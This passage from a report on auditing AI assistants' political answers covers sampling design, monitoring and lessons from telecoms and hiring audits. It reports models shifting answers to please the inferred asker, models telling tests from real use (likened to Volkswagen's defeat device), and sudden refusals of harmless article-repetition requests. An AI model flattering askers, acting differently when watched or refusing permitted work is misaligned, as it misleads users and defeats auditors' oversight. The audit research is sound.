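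Two judges with the same bias can agree perfectly, so people have to check a sample of the scores. An American auditor could draw 400 answers at random, from as many different questions as possible, and have Democrats, Republicans and independents score each one without seeing the judge's score. If the gap between the judge's score and the readers' scores varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of one point, the auditor could use the 400 answers to estimate the judge's average error to within about 0.1 points, then subtract it from the results. If Democrats and Republicans disagree about the error, no single correction is right, and the auditor should publish a separate result for each group.

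Wang and colleagues checked 1,280 items by hand and agreed with their automatic scoring on 98.7% of them. This is reassuring for questions with a correct answer but provides little evidence about slant. They mostly reviewed answers that the program had marked wrong or couldn't read, so they would usually have missed wrong answers marked as right.

An audit that runs for years can lose the model it uses as a judge, because companies retire old models. If the auditor keeps every answer, a new judge can rescore the old ones, and readers can see whether a jump in the results came from the assistant or the new judge.

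### More questions or more repeats

With a fixed budget, an auditor has to choose between asking many questions and asking a few questions many times. The better choice depends on two kinds of variation. Questions differ in the slant they produce, with a standard deviation that can be called s_q. Answers to the same question also differ by chance, with a standard deviation s_r. If the auditor asks Q questions R times each, the variance of the average score is:

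s_q²/Q + s_r²/(QR)

Repeating questions reduces only the second term. An auditor who asks the same 30 questions many times has still sampled only 30 of the many that people might ask, and another 30 might have given a different average.

The table compares two ways to allocate 600 answers, assuming that s_q is 1.0 and s_r is 0.8 on the seven-point scale. An auditor would estimate the real values in a small trial.

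| Design | s_q²/Q | s_r²/(QR) | Standard error of the average | Standard error of a change between two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 questions × 20 | 0.0333 | 0.0011 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 300 questions × 2 | 0.0033 | 0.0011 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The margin of error, about twice the standard error, is 0.36 points in the first design and 0.13 in the second. An average slant of −0.3 could easily be chance with 30 questions but would be a clear finding with 300.

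The last column is the same for both designs because the auditor asks the same questions in both rounds. If an update shifts the scores on all questions by the same amount, the differences between questions cancel out, leaving only the chance variation from each round (√(2 × 0.8²/600) = 0.05). But updates rarely affect all subjects equally. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error doubles to 0.10 with 30 questions but stays at about 0.05 with 300.

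The formula treats the questions as independent, but questions that reword the same topic are not. If all the variation in the German set were between its 50 topics, the standard error could not fall below 0.14 (1/√50).

Repeats are worthwhile when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about a single question. Metaxa and Engler advise asking each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result, though they base this range on their own preliminary research and don't give the calculation. The illustrative figures support their advice, since the standard error for one question falls from 0.57 points with two repeats to 0.18 with 20. Even with 20 repeats, an auditor would have a 36% chance of missing a false statement that appears in 5% of answers. A sensible compromise is to ask a few hundred questions twice for the overall average, and to repeat a small number of important ones 20 times.

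### Who the model takes the asker to be

Repeating a question cannot remove an error that affects every repeat. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) tested whether models adapt their answers to the person they think the auditor is. In April 2026, they put multiple-choice questions from the Political Compass, a Pew political quiz and 15 Pew surveys to six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each question without describing the asker, then repeated the most partisan questions with an opening line such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

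For 500 of the survey questions, the researchers checked whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning Americans. On the 30 most partisan questions, they also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear.

| Description of the asker | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | Models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
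|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

One sentence moved all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. Chance doesn't explain this, because the models usually gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated the main conditions. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and the public's, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left. This is partly because a model that already matches Democrats on three quarters of the questions has little room to move further left.

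Törnberg and Schimmel think that models usually lean left on such tests partly because they tailor their answers to what they predict a researcher wants. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the 353 descriptions were of a researcher, a pollster or someone similar, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift. On a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative, the models placed the asker at 3.9, close to the middle. Describing the asker as a retiree or an ordinary American moved the answers less than a tenth as far as the Republican line did. If a wish to please researchers had caused most of the slant, these descriptions should have removed much of it, although both also mentioned a survey. The models gave their own opinions and their guesses about the asker's wishes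 in the same reply, so the guesses may repeat the opinions.

A model could also read the opening line, "As a conservative Republican", as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but they argue that it can't explain all of it, partly because the models that leaned furthest left at the start moved furthest right. That pattern comes from only six models, so it is suggestive at best.

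The study complicates the idea of a default answer. A user who gives no special instructions may still mention a party, and even a user who mentions nothing leaves clues in the wording. On a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), GPT-5's average Political Compass score moved from −1.07 to +0.47 after the Republican line was added. If an auditor had published only the first figure, Republicans who mention their party would have learned very little about the answers they get.

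But these are answers to quiz questions, given through the API right after the prompt stated the user's party. In the Princeton team's study of real accounts, memory moved answers towards the user's party by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. So the difference between the answers most Democrats and Republicans receive is probably much closer to the Princeton result than to this one.

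An auditor should still measure the default score, because many people never mention their politics, but should publish it alongside the scores for users who say they support each main party. A control in which the user mentions something irrelevant would show whether any personal detail has the same effect. Hagar, for example, gave models a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, and found no detectable change in which sources the models cited. The auditor should also word questions as a user would, rather than as a survey would, so that the wording gives less indication that a researcher is asking.

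### When a system can recognise a test

Carmakers have exploited the difference between a test and ordinary use. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. In a 2014 study, researchers at West Virginia University fitted diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed the laboratory test.

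Volkswagen first blamed technical problems. In September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next diesel models, the company admitted that software in its cars could recognise an emissions test. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is tested on rollers, and turned the emissions controls fully on only when a test seemed to be under way. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

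An AI company could do something similar on purpose by sending an auditor's questions to a more cautious version of the model. The auditor could be easy to spot, since a new account that asks 150 political questions every three hours from a university network doesn't look like an ordinary customer. Nobody seems to have caught a company doing this with political answers. A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone planning it. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people.

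Törnberg and Schimmel found that the share of Democratic answers changed by no more than five points when they told the models that the asker was an AI audit researcher from a university. This offers little reassurance, because the models already took the default questions for research and the comparison was therefore between two recognisable tests.

The West Virginia team found the problem by comparing the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. An auditor can likewise ask the same questions openly, from new accounts with published wordings, and discreetly, through volunteers' accounts with memory off. If the auditor asks 300 questions twice each way and the gap is similar for all of them, the standard error of the gap would again be about 0.05. To tell whether the wording or the accounts caused a gap, the auditor would have to change them separately. Even then, a gap would not prove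 intent. Regulators could force Volkswagen to explain the gap in its cars' results, but a university that found a similar gap in ChatGPT's answers would have to rely on OpenAI's cooperation or a leak.

### The case for monitoring

Even an accurate audit covers only the days on which the auditor asked the questions. In August 2026, Metaxa and Engler argued for asking the same questions every day or week for years. Their reasons form the mnemonic DEEP: language models are dynamic, ephemeral (most answers leave no public record), embedded in larger products and personalised.

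Metaxa and Engler's strongest argument for monitoring is that evidence will otherwise be lost. Anyone who later studies whether chatbots affected turnout in 2026 will need the answers that voters received at the time. They compare monitoring with long-running surveys of the labour market and education, which governments have funded for decades because later research depends on them. They want AI companies to make research access cheaper and universities and foundations to share the necessary systems. Both work at the University of Pennsylvania, where such funding could support their own projects, but that doesn't weaken the argument about lost evidence.

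Frequent questioning doesn't solve all four problems. Asking questions weekly through an API can reveal a change in the model, but not the effects of the app or of memory. Monitoring the app is slow. At the pace that Wang and colleagues used, one account would need 80 hours to ask 200 questions 20 times each, or nearly half of every week.

### What AI Watchman recorded on Israel and abortion

Metaxa and Engler's main example is AI Watchman, a monitoring system that Dai, Metaxa and colleagues built. The team chose 421 social issues, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research topics, and matched them with 3,121 Wikipedia articles. The system sends each article to a model after the words "repeat after me" and records whether the model refuses. In September 2025, average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's model refused about 31% of articles on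 subjects sensitive in China.

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5's rate did not change in the same way. In the week of September 2, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. The Texas legislature was passing a bill against abortion medication at the time. OpenAI had announced no policy change. According to Metaxa and Engler, GPT-5's rate returned to normal a week later.

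These percentages come from small counts, because the team had collected at most ten articles for each topic. The 20% on abortion was two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", which GPT-5 declined to repeat because of medical details. The rise on Israel was probably about four articles. AI Watchman also tests each article only once per round, and a model may refuse an article one day and repeat it the next, as GPT-4.1 did with 173 articles.

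The team therefore reran some articles 100 times on GPT-4.1. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, but it never refused an unrelated article, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman had never recorded a refusal of that article. A single request would have missed this refusal one time in four. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. The reruns show convincingly that refusals were common after the spike, but they can't show how much had changed, because there were no 100-run tests from before it.

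The method also differs greatly from ordinary use. Hardly anyone asks an assistant to repeat a long encyclopedia article, and a model that refuses to copy out "Medical abortion" may still answer a question about it. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, even though the model repeated more than 380 articles longer than one it refused as too long. The system uses the API and imitates ChatGPT by combining the model's results with those of OpenAI's separate moderation filter. It runs every two weeks because a round takes about ten days, although Metaxa and Engler describe it as weekly.

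The timing suggests political pressure as a cause, but with hundreds of topics and constant political news, some changes will always coincide with a relevant event by chance. AI Watchman's results are most useful as leads. A journalist could ask OpenAI what it changed in the first week of September 2025, a question nobody would have known to ask without the record.

### Limiting false alarms

The more topics a monitor follows, the more often it will report changes that never happened. Suppose it tests 200 topics every week and flags any change that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even if nothing changes, it will flag about ten topics a week, or 520 a year (200 × 0.05 × 52), and a reporter could base a story on one of these false changes nearly every week.

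The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The monitor then tests each topic at the 0.025% level, and the expected number of false alarms falls from 520 a year to fewer than three. However, the monitor also misses more real changes. With 20 repeats of one question and the illustrative variation used earlier, a change of 0.5 points would have an even chance of raising an alarm at the 5% level. At the 0.025% level, the change would have to be about 0.9 points to have the same chance.

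The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Wang and colleagues applied to 63 comparisons, is less strict. The auditor ranks the week's 200 results from the least to the most likely to be chance. The threshold is 0.025% for the top result, 0.05% for the second and 0.25% for the tenth, rising with each rank. The auditor finds the lowest-ranked result that passes its threshold and flags it along with everything above it. The method aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of all alarms on average, which suits a monitor whose staff will investigate every alarm anyway.

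The auditor can also filter out false alarms by asking the ten flagged questions again the next day. With enough repeats to use a threshold of 0.5%, only about 2.6 false alarms a year should remain. This adds little work because it involves only ten topics. The auditor has to judge the new answers separately, since combining them with the ones that raised the alarm would carry part of the original error into the second test.

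Some monitors report only movements that are unusual for the topic. Voting Monitor's *Michigan Senate Race 2026*, a page from a site that questions eight consumer AI models every day, reported on November 1 that nothing had moved beyond its "normal daily range". How well this limits false alarms depends on the width of the range. If it covered 95% of ordinary days for each model, a site that followed 35 races with eight models would still see about 14 false alarms a day.

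Comparing each week only with the one before would miss slow drift. A drift of 0.02 points a week would never raise an alarm, but it would add up to about a point in a year. The monitor should also compare each week with a fixed starting period.

### The LLM Election Observatory

Researchers at MIT built the LLM Election Observatory for the 2026 midterms. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, an interview from the university's news office, describes it as a dashboard that shows in real time how popular chatbots respond to questions about the elections. One of its researchers, Chara Podimata, had worked on a similar project earlier. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found that answers changed with demographic details in the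 prompt, and published the data for others to use.

Five of the Observatory's questions appear in Hagar's experiment. They ask what the midterms will mean for the Supreme Court, wars and the economy, whether fraud is likely to play a role, how voters can stay informed, whether recent stories might affect the Michigan candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party will win the Senate. These are open questions that a worried voter might type, and most have no official answer to check against. The Observatory's record is therefore more useful for studying the answers' emphasis, sources and changes over time than for measuring their accuracy.

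Outsiders have already used the archive. Hagar took articles that chatbots had cited on two days in September and built a set of search results with equal numbers from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. For three of the five questions, the Observatory's data contained too few right-leaning articles, so Hagar had to find more elsewhere. The chatbots may have left such articles out, or right-leaning publishers may have written less about those subjects.

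The Algorithms+Elections Project names the Observatory as an example of audits that don't reflect how people use chatbots, because such audits typically use the API and leave out personalisation. The criticism is fair for any claim about what a particular voter saw. It matters less for detecting change, which requires the same conditions every week, because what a chatbot remembers about its users changes over time. The Princeton team collected answers on only four days, so its study can't show whether ChatGPT had answered differently in September.

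## Publishing results and acting on them: what telecoms shows

Monitoring an assistant's answers, even for years, won't improve them unless someone publishes the findings in a form people can use and the company has a reason to respond. Telecoms regulators have dealt with a similar problem for over a decade, because people pay for internet connections whose speed they can't easily check. The US regulator measured connections and published the results. The EU lets customers use an official measurement as proof that their provider has broken its contract.

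### Measuring Broadband America

The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), launched its Measuring Broadband America program in 2011, after Congress told it to inform the public better about broadband. Commercial firms already published speed figures but kept important details of their methods secret, according to *Measuring Broadband America*, a 2023 retrospective by Burger, Krishnaswamy and Schulzrinne that was co-written by an FCC employee.

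The FCC hired SamKnows, a measurement company, which recruited volunteers and sent each of them a small router called a Whitebox. The device tested the household's internet connection automatically when nobody was using it. This avoided the bias from people's tendency to run speed tests when their connection seems slow, and the errors that home Wi-Fi could introduce. The Whitebox exchanged data with servers outside the providers' networks, so no provider had the advantage of being tested within its own network.

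More than 175,000 people volunteered during the first campaign in 2010. When SamKnows later had too few volunteers on a popular plan, the provider emailed a random selection of its subscribers but didn't learn which of them signed up. Volunteers got a dashboard showing how their own connection performed, and could keep the device. They weren't paid, because an earlier British panel had lost fewer members when it didn't pay them, according to the FCC's *Technical Appendix to the Thirteenth MBA Report*.

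The programme had fewer devices than its planners had allowed for. The technical appendix to the first report, the FCC's *Measuring Broadband America* (2011), set a target of up to 10,000. In 2021 there were 5,951 in people's homes, and the report for that year needed data from 2,488. The thirteenth report used 2,025, of which 31% belonged to customers of one provider, CenturyLink. CenturyLink's large share did little to distort the averages, because the FCC calculated a result for each provider and weighted it by the number of subscribers. But some results came from very few homes, such as 41 for Cincinnati Bell's telephone-line service.

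Participating providers signed a code of conduct every year. They promised not to try to "enhance, degrade, or tamper with" the results for any volunteer or provider. They could still upgrade their networks in the normal course of business, and repair a volunteer's line if the volunteer asked. They also agreed not to publish or comment on the data before the FCC released it. The code listed no penalties, so compliance depended on good faith and on the difficulty of identifying the test lines.

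The FCC's *Thirteenth Measuring Broadband America Fixed Broadband Report* covers 30 days in autumn 2022. It counts each provider's telephone-line, cable and fibre services separately, for a total of 12. Between 7 and 11 p.m., the busiest hours, eight services delivered at least the full advertised download speed and the other four delivered 86% to 90% of it. The FCC also used a stricter measure called "80/80", the share of the advertised speed that at least 80% of customers got at least 80% of the time. By that measure, six services still reached 100%, but those using telephone lines reached only 63% to 72%.

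Publication alone seems to have improved a provider's service at least once. In the first report, the cable company Cablevision delivered little more than half its advertised speed at busy times, and a year later it delivered more than it advertised. It is less clear how many customers used the results. Cablefax reports that the US Government Accountability Office recommended studying whether the FCC's performance information was effective.

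The FCC ended its partnership with SamKnows on August 1, 2023, and told volunteers how to stop "unauthorized" data collection by the devices still in their homes, according to the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Measuring Broadband America*. The FCC's *Reports* page dates the last release of fixed-line data to August 2024, and there is no sign of a fourteenth report. The FCC published the raw data every three months, with no restrictions on its use, so researchers can still study the years it covers.

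### Germany's speed test as legal proof

Under Article 4(1) of the EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015, a fixed-line internet contract must state the minimum, normal, maximum and advertised speeds. Under Article 4(4), a significant difference between promised and actual performance counts as a breach of contract if it is continuous or keeps recurring and is established by a measuring tool certified by the national regulator. The customer's remedies depend on national law.

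In Germany, customers have been able to pay less or cancel without notice since December 2021. They must first take 30 measurements, ten on each of three days, using an app from the Bundesnetzagentur, the telecoms regulator. The days must fall within two weeks, with at least one day between them, so a single bad evening isn't enough. The table gives the regulator's thresholds for download speed, with results from its *Netzneutralität in Deutschland 2025/2026*.

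| Speed in the contract | The line falls short if | Completed tests that found this in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | It reaches 90% of this speed on fewer than two of the three days | 72.5% |
| Normal | It reaches this speed in fewer than 90% of measurements | 85.6% |
| Minimum | It drops below this speed on at least two of the three days | 55.0% |

Three thresholds make it harder for a provider to conceal slow periods with a favourable average. A line that is fast at night and unusable every evening might reach its maximum speed but would fail the other two tests.

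In 2025, 32,339 users began the procedure, down from 43,514 the year before, and only 7,598 finished. About 46% of the unfinished attempts ended after one measurement. Many users apparently stopped because their results were good, since the typical speed was 79% of the maximum in unfinished tests and 58% in finished ones. Almost every completed test found a shortfall, but these tests aren't representative of German broadband in general. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) reports that 45.9% of people who used its app to test fixed lines in the year to September 2025 got their full contracted speed, but warns that this sample isn't representative either.

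Proof of a shortfall doesn't settle how much less the customer should pay. The regulator doesn't enforce individual claims, which are mainly a matter for the civil courts. It received about 3,000 substantiated complaints about fixed lines in the year to April 2026, up from about 2,000, and since the start of 2026 it has lacked the staff to follow up every one. *Den zahlosen Tiger zum scharfen Schwert machen durch effektiveren Kundenschutz im Telekommunikationsgesetz* (2025), from the consumer federation vzbv, calls for fixed compensation to replace the undefined right to a reduction. The regulator nevertheless extended the scheme to mobile connections in April 2026.

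### Applying these rules to default answers

Most parts of the two schemes have a possible counterpart for AI assistants.

| Element | Telecoms | Default answers |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer panel | Devices in people's homes | Consenting users' accounts, alongside automated ones |
| Rule against favouritism | Providers may not improve test lines | Companies may not look for auditors' accounts or treat them differently |
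| Open data | Raw measurements, published quarterly | Every answer, except personal details and secret questions still in use |
| Declared service | Speeds in the contract | For example, 98% of answers about voting rules correct in every supported language |
| Lasting shortfall | Below a threshold on two of three days | The same, with new questions each day |

The rule against favouritism would need the FCC's exceptions. A company must remain free to update its model for everybody and to correct an error that a user reports. It should promise not to limit its corrections to the questions it knows an auditor is asking. An outsider can check this by comparing the model's answers to published questions with its answers to secret ones. The FCC's experience suggests that such a promise works best when the company can't tell who is on the panel.

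The German idea of a lasting shortfall also makes companies less likely to fail an audit by chance. Suppose a company declares that its assistant gets 98% of answers about voting rules right. An auditor draws 500 new questions on each of three days, and the assistant fails a day if more than 15 answers (3%) are wrong. If the company's claim is exactly true and errors are independent, the assistant would fail any given day about 5% of the time, but would fail at least two of the three days less than 1% of the time. An assistant that was wrong 4% of the time would fail at least two days in about 94% of audits.

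The FCC's 80/80 measure would be a poor choice for auditing AI assistants because it leaves out the worst-served fifth of users, which could include everyone who asks in Turkish. An auditor should report the results for the worst language and the worst topic alongside the average.

### Where the comparison fails

Two good devices on the same line will measure about the same speed in megabits per second, and hardly any customer wants a slower connection. Political slant has no comparable unit, so no contract could promise "100% balance" in a way that readers of different politics would all accept. The German method therefore suits countable claims, such as the share of correct polling dates or a promise never to recommend a candidate, but it can't establish that users are entitled to a more conservative answer about taxes.

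The telecoms remedy doesn't suit AI assistants well either. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so they have no bill to reduce, and they can already leave at any time. A refund wouldn't restore the vote of someone who missed a deadline because of a wrong answer. Any useful remedy would have to improve the answers that other people get later.

Telecoms measurement also isolates the provider's part of the connection by leaving out home Wi-Fi and distant networks. An auditor of default answers has to include nearly everything that affects the answer. For example, when ChatGPT repeated a small website's mistake about a congressional district, OpenAI had built the search system that relied on that website. The user's wording is the main thing a company could fairly ask an auditor to set aside, and a good assistant should cope even with that.

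The FCC chose its 30 days to avoid hurricanes and other disasters that had cut off many devices. That made sense for measuring typical performance, but an auditor of political answers should include eventful periods, such as the week of an election or the day a minister resigns. People are more likely to ask about politics then, and an assistant is more likely to be out of date.

### What an audit report should contain

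The report should make clear exactly what the auditor tested and when the result stops applying. The entries below are for an invented audit of one assistant before a German state election.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Product and version | Free version, German website, new accounts, default settings; model name as shown on screen |
| Dates | March 1–14, 2027, with the time of every answer |
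| Question set | 600 questions on voting rules, asked once each; 360 published now and 240 after the next audit |
| Standard | The state election office's rules on the day of the answer |
| Result and uncertainty | 15 answers wrong (2.5%); true rate probably between 1.4% and 4.1% |
| Funding and interests | A public grant; one team member worked for a party until 2024 |
| Company's reply | Printed in full, with any corrections the auditor made |
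| When the finding lapses | On a new default model, a change to web search or new voting rules, and in any case on June 14, 2027 |

An audit of slant would also need to report who rated the answers and how much raters from different parties disagreed. The raw percentage is rarely enough. Chan warns that a difference between 95% and 98% adherence to a company's rules may not mean much, and that a low score may only show that a behaviour is hard to instil. For voting facts, the same difference is easier to interpret because, if the test resembles real use, it means 30,000 more wrong answers per million. But 15 wrong room numbers matter much less than 15 wrong deadlines, so the report should list the errors.

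Ten working days should be enough for the company to check a draft for factual errors. The auditor could ask a company that disputes a finding to publish the answers it got to the same questions, along with the settings it used. When OpenAI and Google told the Washington Post that they couldn't reproduce its results, readers had no way to tell why. The FCC's rule against early comment is also worth copying, since without it a company could advertise the favorable parts of a draft while the auditor was still checking the rest.

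Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. This is hard for an outside auditor, who may not hear about a new system prompt. Regular monitoring would help, because the auditor could mark the finding "under review" as soon as the answers changed. A fixed expiry date would cover changes that monitoring misses. Each finding's current status should appear on a public web page, because copies of the original report will keep circulating after the finding lapses.

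### What could follow from a bad result

| Consequence | What the company must do | Where it fits best | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Nothing | Slant | The company ignores it |
| Duty to explain | State the cause and its response, in public | Sudden changes and repeated errors | Empty statements |
| Correction and retest | Fix the fault and accept a new test | Factual errors | It fixes only the tested questions |
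| Notice of changes | Announce changes to defaults | All assistants, whatever their results | Too many trivial notices |
| Fines | Pay | False claims and broken duties | Pressure on political content |

Within AI, publishing the results is the best-supported way to act on an audit, though the evidence comes from a different technology. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial software for recognising a person's gender from a photograph was much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for other groups. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year, the three companies named in the first audit had cut their error rates for these women by 18 to 30 percentage points, without any order from a regulator. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23%. Nobody had measured these two companies earlier,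 so the comparison can't show how much they had changed. The retest also used the same photographs as the original.

They also faced little disagreement about what improvement meant. A company whose assistant leans left according to one audit and right according to another has no agreed target, and might reasonably do nothing. A duty to explain its decision would at least make its reasons public. Chan's outline for incident reports could serve as a template. It covers the fault and its severity, how the company investigated and responded, and what it changed to prevent a repeat. If OpenAI had owed such an explanation in September 2025, the public might know why its models refused more requests about abortion that month. A government that demanded explanations of lawful political answers would face the free speech objections already described, so the duty would be safest as a voluntary commitment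 or a condition of membership in an industry scheme.

A retest can easily make a company look better than it is. Suppose an assistant answers each of 20 difficult questions wrong half the time. An auditor who asks each question once will find about ten errors. If the auditor then retests only those ten questions, about five answers will be right, and the error rate will seem to have halved even though the assistant hasn't changed. A fair retest repeats the whole set and adds new questions on the same subjects. It should be done soon enough to help voters before the election, and again a few months later to check that the corrections still hold after the next model update.

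Notice of changes would help auditors even when nothing is wrong. Companies change their products constantly, and listing every change would make the important ones hard to find. A workable rule might cover a new default model, a change in whether memory or web search is on by default, and any new instruction about politics. Companies sometimes have to fix a dangerous fault at once, so they could give notice within a few days after a change rather than before it.

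Fines, which the EU can already impose under the DSA, are the clearest incentive but also the most dangerous, because a company could most easily avoid a fine for slanted answers by making its assistant refuse to discuss politics. A fine for secretly favouring an auditor's accounts is much less risky because, as with false claims about accuracy, the authority can prove the offence without judging anybody's politics.

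### Scores as ammunition

People who had no part in an audit can misuse its results. Verizon soon used its rival Cablevision's poor result in the FCC's first report in advertisements. In early 2012, Cablevision sued, arguing that the figures were out of date because newer FCC data showed a large improvement. A slant score would be even more tempting to quote. A campaign could cite one bad answer as proof that an assistant works for its opponents, and an official could use an average of −0.3 on a seven-point scale to justify demanding a company's internal records.

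An auditor can't prevent this but can make it harder. It can report results for facts, refusals and slant separately, so that there is no single number to put in a headline. Beside each result, it can print a short note on what the result doesn't show, such as whether the company intended the slant. It can also publicly correct misquotations, whichever side they help. If it publishes every answer, journalists can check whether a quoted example is typical.

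Companies, by contrast, are tempted to use an audit as a seal of approval. An assistant that got polling dates right in March might still be advertised as "independently audited" during a September election, even though its model had been updated twice and the audit never tested for slant. The auditor's contract or terms of use could require anyone who advertises a result to state its date, subject and status. But a badly designed law can produce meaningless seals even if everyone quotes the audits correctly.

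### New York City's hiring audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 15% of women, the women's ratio is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes this result and meets the other requirements has complied and can truthfully call the tool audited.

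Few employers have published anything. For a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover. Auditors also told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

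The city relied mainly on complaints, but candidates can hardly complain if they don't know that software rejected them. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had received only two complaints in about two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

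A law on default answers could copy the independent auditor and the annual report while avoiding most of these faults. It could name the assistants it covers, for example by number of users, so that companies could not decide for themselves whether it applied. The auditor could send the report straight to a public register so that the company could not withhold it. The law could set a pass mark for factual claims and forbid anyone to describe a slant measurement as a pass. A supervisor would also need to run its own checks without waiting for complaints, because users who receive slanted answers, like rejected job applicants, are unlikely to know that anything went wrong. There are only a handful of large assistants to list, so the register could fit on one page, and missing and bad reports would both be easy to see.
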